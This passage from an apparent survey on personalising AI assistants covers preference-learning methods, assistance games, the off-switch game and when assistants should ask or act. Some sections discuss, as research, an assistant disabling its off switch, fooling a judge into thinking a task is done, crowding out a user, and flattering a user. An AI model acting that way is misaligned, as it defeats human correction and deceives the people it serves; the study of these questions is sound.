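where everyone shares e_0 and o_i is the user's personal offset. Li and colleagues train the embeddings and the assistant together on comparisons that carry a user's identity. Each comparison counts once with that user's embedding and once with e_0 alone, so the assistant also learns a default for people it hasn't met. Another version builds each embedding from a small set of shared cluster centres, much like PAL's prototypes.

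In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave simulated tastes to ten raters from the Reddit data. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained assistant wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the other three. Li and colleagues count this as a success, because an absolute preference for shorter text implies that an empty response is best, and the assistant produced one without ever having seen one. With a real user it would be a failure, because someone who always picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary, and those choices don't show at what length a summary becomes too short.

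Another P-RLHF experiment used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the replies. The comparison model was trained on the same data and could read what each person had written about themselves, but it had no embedding of that person. P-RLHF won 62–66% of comparisons against it. This test covered only 76 samples from 20 people, and GPT-4o judged the responses while playing the part of each person. In a larger test with 70 people, P-RLHF won 65% of comparisons without using the self-descriptions. The people themselves did not judge the responses in either test.

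A table of embeddings has no entry for someone who signs up after training. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that in variational preference learning, one network reads a user's comparisons and outputs a latent variable z, a set of numbers that summarises the user's preferences. Another network uses z to score new responses. This method can therefore give a new user a z immediately from a few comparisons, with no further training. According to *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), the method's inventors tested it on only a few artificial users.

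### Adapting from a few examples

Language models can often pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt. Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) trains a model to do this with users' preferences. In each training step, the prompt contains a few comparisons that one user has labelled, followed by a new question with two possible answers. Training raises the probability of the answer this user preferred relative to the other. After training on many users, the model can adapt to a new one from a few labelled pairs without changing its weights. The number of pairs limits how finely it can tell users apart. Eight two-way choices have 2⁸ = 256 possible outcomes, so they can distinguish at most 256 kinds of user.

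The model can also write a short description of the user before it answers. Singh and colleagues train this step by rewarding the model when its description is close to the simulated user's actual one. A related method, PLUS, trains a model with reinforcement learning to summarize users, and a reward model uses the summaries when it scores responses. Ana could read and correct a written summary, but not an embedding.

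Singh and colleagues generated over a million comparisons by simulated users. They gave each user a persona and had a language model choose as that person would. Where the persona left a choice open, the language model picked at random and added the new preference to the persona. This made the simulated users much more consistent, with the average uncertainty in their labels falling from roughly that of a 66/34 split to that of a 97/3 split. Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when users disagreed too much with one another. Real people are probably less consistent than these simulated users and disagree with one another more.

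On average, FSPO's responses won 87% of comparisons with unpersonalised ones when a language model judged on behalf of the simulated users. The win rate was lower with real people. In a study with 50 participants and 11 questions, people preferred FSPO's responses 68.2% of the time over the original model's and 72.3% of the time over those of a model trained to imitate varied responses from the dataset.

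Some of that 20-point lead may come from better training in general rather than from personalisation. In the largest simulated test, with 1,500 personas, FSPO without written descriptions won 82.6% of comparisons with the original model. IPO, the ordinary preference-training method that this version builds on, won 72.4%, and variational preference learning won 67.3%. The human study didn't compare FSPO with IPO. A better control would give each person two responses from the same system, one tailored to them and one tailored to somebody else. Shenfeld and colleagues compared personalised responses with GPT-4o's defaults, which also doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation.

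In simulation, the written descriptions raised FSPO's win rate from 82.6% to 90.3%, almost as high as the 90.9% that the original model reached when it could read the true persona. If Ana could describe herself as well as the true persona describes a simulated user, prompting the original model would have worked about as well as training it. FSPO is more useful for people who can't or won't describe themselves that well.

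### Changing the weights after each reply

Users seldom stop to label pairs of responses, but they often send another message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on those messages directly, using a method called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The assistant says yes but adds an explanation, and the user complains. SDPO gives the same model the original request again, this time with the complaint attached, and computes how likely each token (a word or part of a word) of the first answer has become:

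A_i = log P(token i, given the request and the reply) − log P(token i, given the request)

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. Training makes tokens with a positive A_i more likely and tokens with a negative A_i less likely. In the example, the tokens of the unwanted explanation get negative values.

Suppose Ben's assistant asks "Shall I send this?" and he replies "You could have just sent it." If the first token of the question had a probability of 0.6 before the reply and 0.15 after it, A_i is log(0.15/0.6), or about −1.4. The update makes the assistant less likely to ask next time, even though Ben never rated anything. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that training on this signal implicitly maximises the user's reward, under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model interprets their replies.

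The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. One of them, Qwen3-8B, improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers beat a reference model's, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of instruction following. A smaller model gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and coding prompts. These gains show that users' replies are useful for training, but each model was trained on everyone's replies together, and the experiment on adapting to individuals used simulated users.

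As with any correction, the scope of Ben's remark is unclear, and once the lesson is in the weights, Ben can't look up what the assistant learned and narrow it. Unless he has his own weights, the update also changes the assistant Ana uses.

### Eight methods on the same data

The results so far come from each method's own inventors, who used different datasets. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on the same three datasets, which differ in how much the users disagree:

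| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which anyone disagrees | Pairs on which at least 30% depart from the majority | How often the majority vote matches a given user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Six simulated profiles with opposed tastes | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models in place of people | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | Five human raters | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

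The most accurate method on all three was a reward model that uses Li and colleagues' approach. It did up to 6% better than training a separate reward model for each user, which came second overall. Where users strongly disagreed, the gap between methods reached 36%. On the Reddit data, the only set with real people, almost all the methods performed about equally well. The exception was a method that retrieves a user's past comparisons and puts them in the prompt. It did little better than guessing on any dataset, probably because the 7-billion-parameter model was too weak to use them. (A later section covers how well current assistants use stored text.)

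The Reddit result is consistent with Shashidhar and colleagues, who found a gain of about one point on the same kind of data. It suggests that personal models add little when people mostly agree, but it doesn't show that people mostly agree about what they want from an assistant. Chen and colleagues note that existing datasets rely on strict rubrics, which leave raters less room to follow their own taste.

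Average accuracy also doesn't show how well a method serves unusual users. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model served this user badly, while a separate model served them well. The method with the best average accuracy captured only some of their preferences, presumably because learning from other users pulled its predictions towards those users' preferences. That method may therefore not be the best one for Ana if her tastes are rare enough.

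Dong and colleagues also found that personalisation can make a reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning, an effect they call the personalisation tax. They took a reward model that was already good at recognising safe and well-reasoned responses and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Its performance on the safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell by up to 20% with the two simulated datasets but hardly changed with the Reddit data. The test measures how a reward model scores responses, so it isn't clear how much less safe an assistant would become after training on those scores. Still, the result counts against Gârbacea's claim that nobody loses from personalisation.

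A developer can try to avoid the tax by splitting the reward into a shared part and a personal part:

r_u(x, y) = r_0(x, y) + w_u · φ(x, y)

The shared part r_0 covers matters such as accuracy and safety, and the personal part covers style. Gârbacea proposes this kind of division. The formula alone doesn't enforce this division, because a large enough personal term can outweigh r_0. The developer would have to cap the personal term or rule out some responses regardless of their score. A later section discusses where the limits should be. Even within them, a reward model that learns from one person's ratings can learn to flatter that person.

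### Storage costs and new users

Storing a full copy of the model for every user would be far too expensive. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so 100 million users would need 1.4 billion gigabytes. But a personal model can be much smaller. In P-RLHF's tests, each user's embedding was the size of ten tokens. For a typical 7-billion-parameter model, that is 40,960 numbers, or about 82 kilobytes. Embeddings for 100 million users would take up about 8 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. PAL needs only a handful of numbers per user.

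Methods that change the weights, like SDPO, need more space, but a developer can confine the changes to an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the shared model. Gârbacea cites S-LoRA, which serves thousands of adapters at once on a single graphics processor. She accepts that memory bandwidth and new users still cause difficulties, but regards both as engineering problems.

I think testing and privacy are harder problems than storage. No developer can test 100 million personal assistants as thoroughly as a single shared one. A profile can also reveal more than the user meant to share. Gârbacea warns that someone could infer political views or health conditions from seemingly harmless preferences about style and content.

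New users are the other practical difficulty. Dong and colleagues gave several methods 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from each new user of Personal-LLM. Group preference optimisation, which learns from many users how to adapt to the next one, came close to the accuracy of individual models trained on 100,000 comparisons. Finding the most similar existing user and using their reward model was barely better than using the pooled model. But even 30 comparisons is a lot to ask of someone who wants help with a small task, such as moving a meeting. Some methods need ten or fewer, but the evidence for them comes mostly from simulated users or fairly simple questions.

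The usual answer is to start each new user with the shared default and move away from it as evidence comes in. How far to move depends on how harmful a mistake would be as well as on which type of user is most likely. The new user who has made one choice typical of Ben is 77% likely to be like him. Suppose, as before, that an unapproved email does Ana 4 units of harm and a needless question does Ben 1. Sending the email without asking then has an expected harm of 0.23 × 4, or about 0.94 using the unrounded probability, while asking has one of 0.77. The assistant should therefore still ask, even though the user is probably like Ben. After a second such choice, the expected harm is 0.34 from sending and 0.91 from asking, so the assistant should send the email.

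## An assistant that stays uncertain about the user's goal

In the last example, the assistant put the chance that a new user was like Ben at 77%, and it still did better to ask before sending. It stayed uncertain only because it had seen so few choices. A third view of assistance makes uncertainty part of the objective. The assistant's only aim is to maximise the user's reward, and it assumes from the start that it doesn't know what that reward is. It therefore treats even an order to stop as evidence about its own goal.

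The formal version is the assistance game, in which a user and an assistant share a reward function that only the user knows at the start. Unlike in RLHF, the assistant learns what the user wants while helping, and the user can act in ways that make the learning easier.

### A user with a hidden goal

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an early version, designed with desktop software in mind, such as programs that sort email or find files. The user picks a goal from a finite list, for example a folder to open. The assistant sees the screen and every click but not the goal. The two take turns, and on its turn the assistant can offer a shortcut or do nothing. It aims to maximise the user's total reward, which here means getting to the folder in few clicks.

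Fern and colleagues prove that even in this simple problem, choosing the assistant's best actions is PSPACE-complete, which means there is no known efficient way to solve it exactly. The proof relies on an unusual user whose clicks give almost no information about the goal until it is too late to help, so ordinary users may be easier to assist.

Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, introduced a more restricted model in which the user is competent, accepts any help that serves the goal, and loses nothing by ignoring the rest. In this model, a simple rule that doesn't plan ahead does nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal. The expected number of shortcuts it misses is at most the entropy of the goals, which is about 10 for a thousand equally likely folders. A user can ignore a wrong shortcut with almost no loss, but a wrongly sent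 email does Ana some harm, so this guarantee doesn't cover her case.

### The assistance game

Fern and colleagues treat the user as part of the environment, with fixed habits that the assistant has to predict. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the user a second player. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour.) Their game has these elements:

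- a set of states s, such as the contents of Ana's calendar and inbox
- a set of actions for the user and another for the assistant
- a reward parameter θ (theta), which describes what the user wants and which only the user observes
- a shared reward R(s, a_U, a_A; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and θ
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a starting distribution over states and values of θ that both players know, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

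Both players try to maximise the expected sum of γ^t R over all time steps t. The assistant wants the user to get what they want, and never wants those things for itself. If Ana's behaviour shows that she wants coffee, the assistant should want Ana to have coffee.

After each action by the user, the assistant updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) is proportional to b(θ) × P(a_U | s, θ)

The last factor is the assistant's model of the user, which gives the probability that someone who wants θ would take this action. The 77% for the new user came from applying this rule to two values of θ, with the Bradley-Terry formula as the user model.

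A user who knows that the assistant is learning from her may act differently than she would alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who wants office supplies and values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. But if the robot expects her to act as if alone and sees her make two staples, it will infer that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

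The person teaches and the robot learns because they share a reward, without anyone programming either behavior. The shared reward also gives an assistant a reason to ask questions, since an answer can improve everything it does afterwards.

To find the best joint strategy, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard planning problem in which a single decision-maker can't see part of the state. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ, so a game with 1,000 world states and 50 possible values of θ has 50,000 hidden states. They prove that the assistant can play optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, without the full history. This makes the problem exponentially easier than a general game between two players with private information, though still hard.

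The reduction assumes the user and assistant can agree on a joint strategy before play starts, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. The assistant can learn the wrong lesson if Ana teaches in a way it doesn't expect.

### When the assistant lets the user stop it

An assistant that is certain of its goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. An uncertain one may prefer to leave the decision to the user. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when it would, using a model in which the assistant has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the user to allow it or switch the assistant off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

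Suppose Ana's assistant has drafted a reply that accepts a new meeting time. The assistant estimates a 90% chance that sending the reply is worth 2 to her, and a 10% chance that it is worth −10 because she can't make that time. Sending it without checking with her has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. If she sees the draft first, and always approves a good reply and blocks a bad one, the expected value is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is 1.0 higher.

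In general the incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the unknown value of the action to the user and π(U) is the chance that the user allows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the user is rational, and that it is positive whenever the assistant gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. An assistant that is 99% sure still gains by waiting, though not by much.

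Both conditions matter. If the assistant is certain that the reply is worth 2, Ana's check can only block a good reply, so the assistant does better to send without asking unless she is perfectly reliable. If the assistant is uncertain as before but Ana is noisily rational, the better choice depends on β. With β = 1, waiting is worth 1.59, well above the 0.8 from sending without asking. With β = 0.1, she approves the good reply only 55% of the time and the bad one 27% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.72 and the assistant should send without asking. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

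When the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive splits into two parts:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and a correction means the user overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is what the assistant gains because the user's corrections aren't random, and the second is the loss it would expect if they were.

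*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version of the problem where the user first communicates a preference and the assistant uses machine learning to estimate that preference's value. If the user is boundedly rational, the assistant will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the user wants. An ordinary reward model outputs a single score, which doesn't express this uncertainty.

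Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an assistant creates the most value when its uncertainty about the user's goal matches the evidence, so developers can't simply make it as doubtful as possible. An underconfident assistant is ineffective, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The game is also narrower than a working day with Ana. The switch is the assistant's only source of information about what she wants. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. A real assistant can often read the user's mail. Waiting is also free in the game. If looking at the draft costs Ana more than 1 unit of attention, the assistant in the example does better to send it. (The next section works out when a question is worth its cost.)

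### Reading an action as a signal

An assistant that misunderstands why people act as they do can be impossible to correct, even for a fully rational user. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The user places the third block and a robot places the fourth. The user wants either a low shape, which needs both remaining blocks beside the stack, or a tall shape, which needs one beside it and one on top. Each correct placement scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

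Suppose the user wants the low shape and puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that people act as if they were alone. A user who wanted the low shape would certainly have made this move. One who wanted the tall shape could have started with either block, so the chance of this move would be one half. If b is the robot's prior belief in the low shape, its new belief is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

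With b = 0.30 this is 0.6/1.3, or 0.46. The tall shape still looks more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. The user could not have prevented this by putting her block on top, because the robot would then have been sure that she wanted the tall shape and put its own block at the side. If b is below one third, the robot builds the tall shape whatever she does. The formula already assumes that the user is perfectly rational, so assuming she has better judgement doesn't help.

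The ceiling disappears if the robot reads the move as a deliberate signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get there in steps. First, they imagine the naive robot described above but let it choose noisily, so that it usually but not always takes the action it rates higher. Next, they imagine a user who anticipates that robot's responses. With b = 0.30 and β = 1 for the robot, her options have these expected values:

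| What the user wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.92 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.08 | 1.76 |

When the user worked alone, the two moves were equally good if she wanted the tall shape. Now placing the block on top is clearly better, because the robot is less likely to misread it, so only a user who wants the low shape would place it at the side. A robot that reasons about this user becomes certain she wants the low shape when it sees a block at the side, and it completes the right structure. This certainty requires a perfectly rational user. If she has a β of 3, the robot's belief in the low shape rises from 0.30 to about 0.79, which is still enough for it to complete the right structure.

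Much of everyday language works this way. If Ana knows that her assistant takes "deal with it" as permission to send a reply, she will write "draft a reply" when she wants to check it first. "Deal with it" then becomes good evidence that she doesn't want to check the reply.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy if every goal has its own signal and the user loses nothing by sending it. In the block example, the user who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting at the top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games in which two goals share a signal to future work. The rationality required of the user can also grow quickly. If the imagined naive robot hardly ever makes a mistake and b is below one third, the user gains almost nothing from signalling, so only an extremely careful user would do it.

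The signal-reading robot risks seeing signals where there are none. Suppose 30% of users want the low shape and everyone acts as if alone. The naive robot always builds the tall shape and is wrong 30% of the time. The signal-reading robot is wrong whenever a user who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side, which is 35% of the time. If users do signal, the naive robot is still wrong 30% of the time and the signal-reading robot is never wrong. In this example, reading signals therefore raises the error rate by 5 percentage points if users don't signal and lowers it by 30 if they do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the signal-reading robot also gives users more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do.

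*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to words and actions together. In one example, a person puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to work out how many to get. For each possible goal, it computes a plan for both of them to reach it, then uses a language model to estimate how likely a person with that plan would be to say those words. It then acts to minimise the expected cost of reaching the goal. The method was more accurate and more helpful than both GPT-4V and an assistant that took the instructions literally.

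Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also found a problem with the Bayesian update. If the assistant counts its own past behaviour as evidence, it may infer from having done nothing so far that the user's goal is one that needs no help. It therefore has to update only on what the user does and says.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could check every possible goal because there were so few. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a game with more than 10^400 possible goals, which is too many to check. A user and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations with ten block types, counting air as one. The user can see a blueprint, but the assistant can't. Both players earn 1 point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 for each mistake.

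They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. An assistant trained with PPO could build a house when it was given the blueprint. Without the blueprint, nearly every block it placed early in training was wrong. The reward was also noisy, because it was shared with the user and so rose and fell with the user's own moves. The clearest pattern in the reward was that placing blocks lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

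One attempted fix rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by keeping the user from building so that it could do the work itself.

Their own algorithm separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and can see the whole board. An assistant knows neither the reward nor what the user will do next, so AssistanceZero trains a network to fill in both. The network has four outputs:

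1. how promising each of the assistant's actions looks
2. how much reward is still to come
3. the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house
4. the probability of each action the user might take next.

To choose a move, the algorithm simulates many possible futures. In each one, it picks an action for the assistant, draws the user's response from the fourth output, and scores the result by averaging over the possible houses given by the third output. The network can learn from its errors during training because the true blueprint and the user's actual moves are available afterwards.

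With a simulated user who had learned from recordings of real players, the results on new houses were:

| Assistant | Share of house finished | User's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained network did just as well without the search, so the advantage over PPO came from how it learned and not from extra computation during play.

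Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Nobody told them which helper they had. They rated each helper's helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

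Participants were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks itself. One removed block doesn't show how much else the player wants removed, but the assistant had learned from other houses that walls are usually the same height throughout.

This is good evidence that an assistant can be useful while very uncertain about the goal. It doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare the two. They explain that raters would struggle to say whether a single move left was better than a move up. The imitation-trained assistant was also a fairly weak baseline, since its examples of human helping came from only nine recorded sessions.

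### What learning can guarantee

AssistanceZero learned from a user model that its developers had fixed in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a user and an assistant can do if they have to learn to work together. In each of T rounds, the user sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward.

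The problem is hard because the user and the assistant have so many possible conventions. With ten preferences, ten user actions and ten assistant actions, the user has 10^10 ways to assign actions to preferences and the assistant has 10^10 ways to respond, which makes 10^20 pairs of strategies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that avoid searching these pairs one by one and whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

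Over T rounds, the total shortfall against that 63% grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the user and assistant agree in advance on a code that links sequences of user actions to assistant strategies, the total grows only as the square root of T, and halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rounds.

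These are worst-case results, and a typical user may be much easier to learn from. But the results depend on conditions that are hard to meet. The user has to follow a learning algorithm too, which Ben is unlikely to do. The assistant has to see the actual reward after every round, but Ben usually says nothing after an email is sent. The user's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what has happened, as when one embarrassing email makes someone want to see every draft. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits without this last condition.

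### From block building to open-ended requests

The difficulty of exact planning no longer looks like a decisive objection, because an assistant doesn't need a perfect strategy. AssistanceZero found a useful one in a game far too large to solve exactly. But it relied on a house-building simulator that ran about a hundred times faster than Minecraft, and no such simulator exists for Ana's working life.

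The model of the user is a more serious problem, since every update depends on it. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of Minecraft players. One that was close to the noisily rational model finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models that only imitated recorded players were too slow, finishing about 9%. The best model combined imitation with planning and finished 26%. The assistants that trained with near-optimal users performed worst. The recordings required only five people and 18 sessions, but building a house is one task with a visible result. A personal assistant would need a model of how people behave across thousands of tasks.

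An assistant can also be uncertain about the user model. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) gives the user two hidden parameters, one for the reward and one for biases, and has the assistant offer advice while it is unsure of both. This is more realistic, but the assistant now has to infer both parameters from the same behaviour, and a later section explains why it often can't.

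The assistant also needs a starting distribution over goals. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so if the true goal isn't among those the assistant considers, no amount of evidence will lead to it. In Minecraft the network gives every block type some probability at every location, which leaves no house out. It is much harder to cover everything Ana might mean by "deal with it". She might want the meeting moved without the third attendee finding out who asked. (Her wishes may also conflict with the attendee's, and the games described here have only one human; a later section takes up the others.)

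Laidlaw and colleagues propose a way to apply the method to language models. The actions would be the messages in a conversation, and the hidden reward parameter would be a written task description drawn from a large collection. One language model would play a user with that task, and another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Because the reward would depend on the whole conversation, training would encourage the assistant to ask about unclear requests. RLHF does little to encourage this because it usually compares single replies.

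They also expect less deception, because an assistant that fooled the simulated user into thinking the task was done would still get a low score from the judge. This is plausible when the judge can check the result independently. In programming, the reward could come from tests the user never sees, so the assistant would gain by fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed. If the judge sees only the conversation, the assistant could learn to fool the judge too.

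The proposal would also need the right goals. A judge that checks only whether the meeting has moved would give a full score to an assistant that emailed Ana's colleague without showing her the draft. Training an assistant that learns to treat Ana and Ben differently would require task descriptions that include how each of them wants to be helped, and simulated users who reveal it as real people do, through offhand remarks and occasional complaints.

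## Letting users say what they want

Another view is that users should direct their assistants explicitly, by writing standing instructions, editing a list of preferences, or answering questions. Ana could tell her assistant, "Show me every email before you send it," which it might otherwise have to infer from her offhand remarks. The assistant still has to interpret what users say, but it lets them decide what they want.

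### Direct control or delegation

Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, argued about this at two conferences long before today's assistants existed.

Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users point at what they want and each action has an immediate result that they can reverse. His FilmFinder displayed 1,500 films as dots. When the user moved a slider for length or year, the display changed within a tenth of a second. Shneiderman argued that users need to predict what a system will do, because otherwise they don't feel in control or take responsibility for the result. If pilots or nuclear operators aren't sure what an automatic system will do, they tend to switch it off in an emergency, when it might have helped. He also doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything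 a person would notice. For example, in a display of 4,700 juvenile-justice cases, his team had noticed an odd line of dots that they first took for a bug but that turned out to be drug arrests from a single day.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, built agents that watched what users did, learned their interests and took the initiative. She argued that people with too much to do have to delegate, however good their tools are. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want somebody else to do it. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A user could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and finish within two months, and the agent haggled within those limits. Because users set the limits themselves, they could delegate the sale without the agent having to guess what they wanted.

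Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title suggests. Maes saw agents as an addition to direct control, and wanted users to understand their agent and be able to bypass it. In one of her slides, she told designers to show users the agent's model of them, and Shneiderman praised this advice. He accepted software that adapts out of sight, as long as its controls keep doing the same thing, just as a car's pedal does while the engine adapts.

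Maes also said that she had concentrated on tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting a web page. A mistaken email sent in Ana's name can do more harm, so Shneiderman's demand for predictability applies more strongly to today's assistants than it did to most of the agents Maes described.

### When to act, ask or do nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz looked for a rule that would combine the two approaches. His program LookOut read each email a user opened and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask whether to do so, or do nothing.

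Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value for the user. Suppose a wanted action is worth 10, an unwanted one −20 and doing nothing 0, and a question costs the user 2. If the user answers correctly, asking leads to the action only when it is wanted. The expected values are

- act: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20
- ask: 10p − 2
- do nothing: 0

The assistant should ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.9, do nothing when p is lower, and act without asking when p is higher. If a question reduces the value by 6 for Ben, who hates interruptions, the value of asking falls to 10p − 6, and the assistant should ask him only when p is between 0.6 and 0.7. If a question reduces the value by more than about 6.7, the assistant should never ask him. Suppose a question reduces the value by 2 for Ana, and the assistant is 80% sure that each of them wants an email sent. It should ask Ana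 and send Ben's email without asking.

The values also change with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and that doing nothing is worse when a user who wants help is in a hurry. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Ben could have told LookOut how sure to be before it acted, which would have given him some of the control Shneiderman argued for over the kind of agent Maes wanted.

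The calculation assumes that Ana reads the question and answers it correctly. If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking is worth 11p − 4, and the range of p where asking is best shrinks from 0.2–0.9 to about 0.36–0.84. If she approves everything without looking, asking has the same result as acting but is worth 2 less.

The rule also treats each decision separately, which undervalues an answer that the assistant can use again. Suppose p is 0.95 and ten similar requests are coming. Acting every time is worth 85 in total, assuming that Ben never says whether he minded. Asking once, at a cost of 6 to Ben, and applying the answer to all ten is worth 89. (If Ben complained after the first unwanted action, acting would teach the assistant as much as asking.)

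### Choosing the question

An assistant could ask a new user dozens of questions. Researchers often rank them by expected information gain, which is how much the answer is likely to reduce the assistant's uncertainty. A yes-or-no question can gain at most 1 bit, as *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) explains. If there are eight equally likely kinds of user, a question that splits them four and four gains the full 1 bit, while one that picks out just one of the eight gains only 0.54 bits.

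More generally, if θ is what the assistant wants to learn and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty,

gain = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer, given θ)

*BED-LLM* (2025) illustrates why the second term matters. An assistant trying to learn someone's taste in films could ask about ice cream. It can't predict the answer, so the first term is large. But the answer would be just as unpredictable if it already knew which films the person liked, so the second term is equally large and the gain is zero. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) uses information gain to choose which two options to ask a user to compare, and adds that users must be able to answer reliably.

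Information gain doesn't measure the stakes. If the assistant is equally unsure whether Ana likes exclamation marks and whether she minds unapproved emails, asking either question gains 1 bit, although the second matters far more. Horvitz's rule does include the stakes, so a good assistant needs both calculations.

A user's answer to one question can also help predict their other preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system that first uses complete preference profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. CAPE then asks each new user five questions and infers their other preferences. In tests on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense questions, its responses matched simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the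 time. A questioner trained by reinforcement learning reached 68.5%, even though it had 8 billion parameters and CAPE's model of users had about 12,000. Most of the advantage came from the learned correlations. Choosing each question based on earlier answers saved only about one additional question per conversation.

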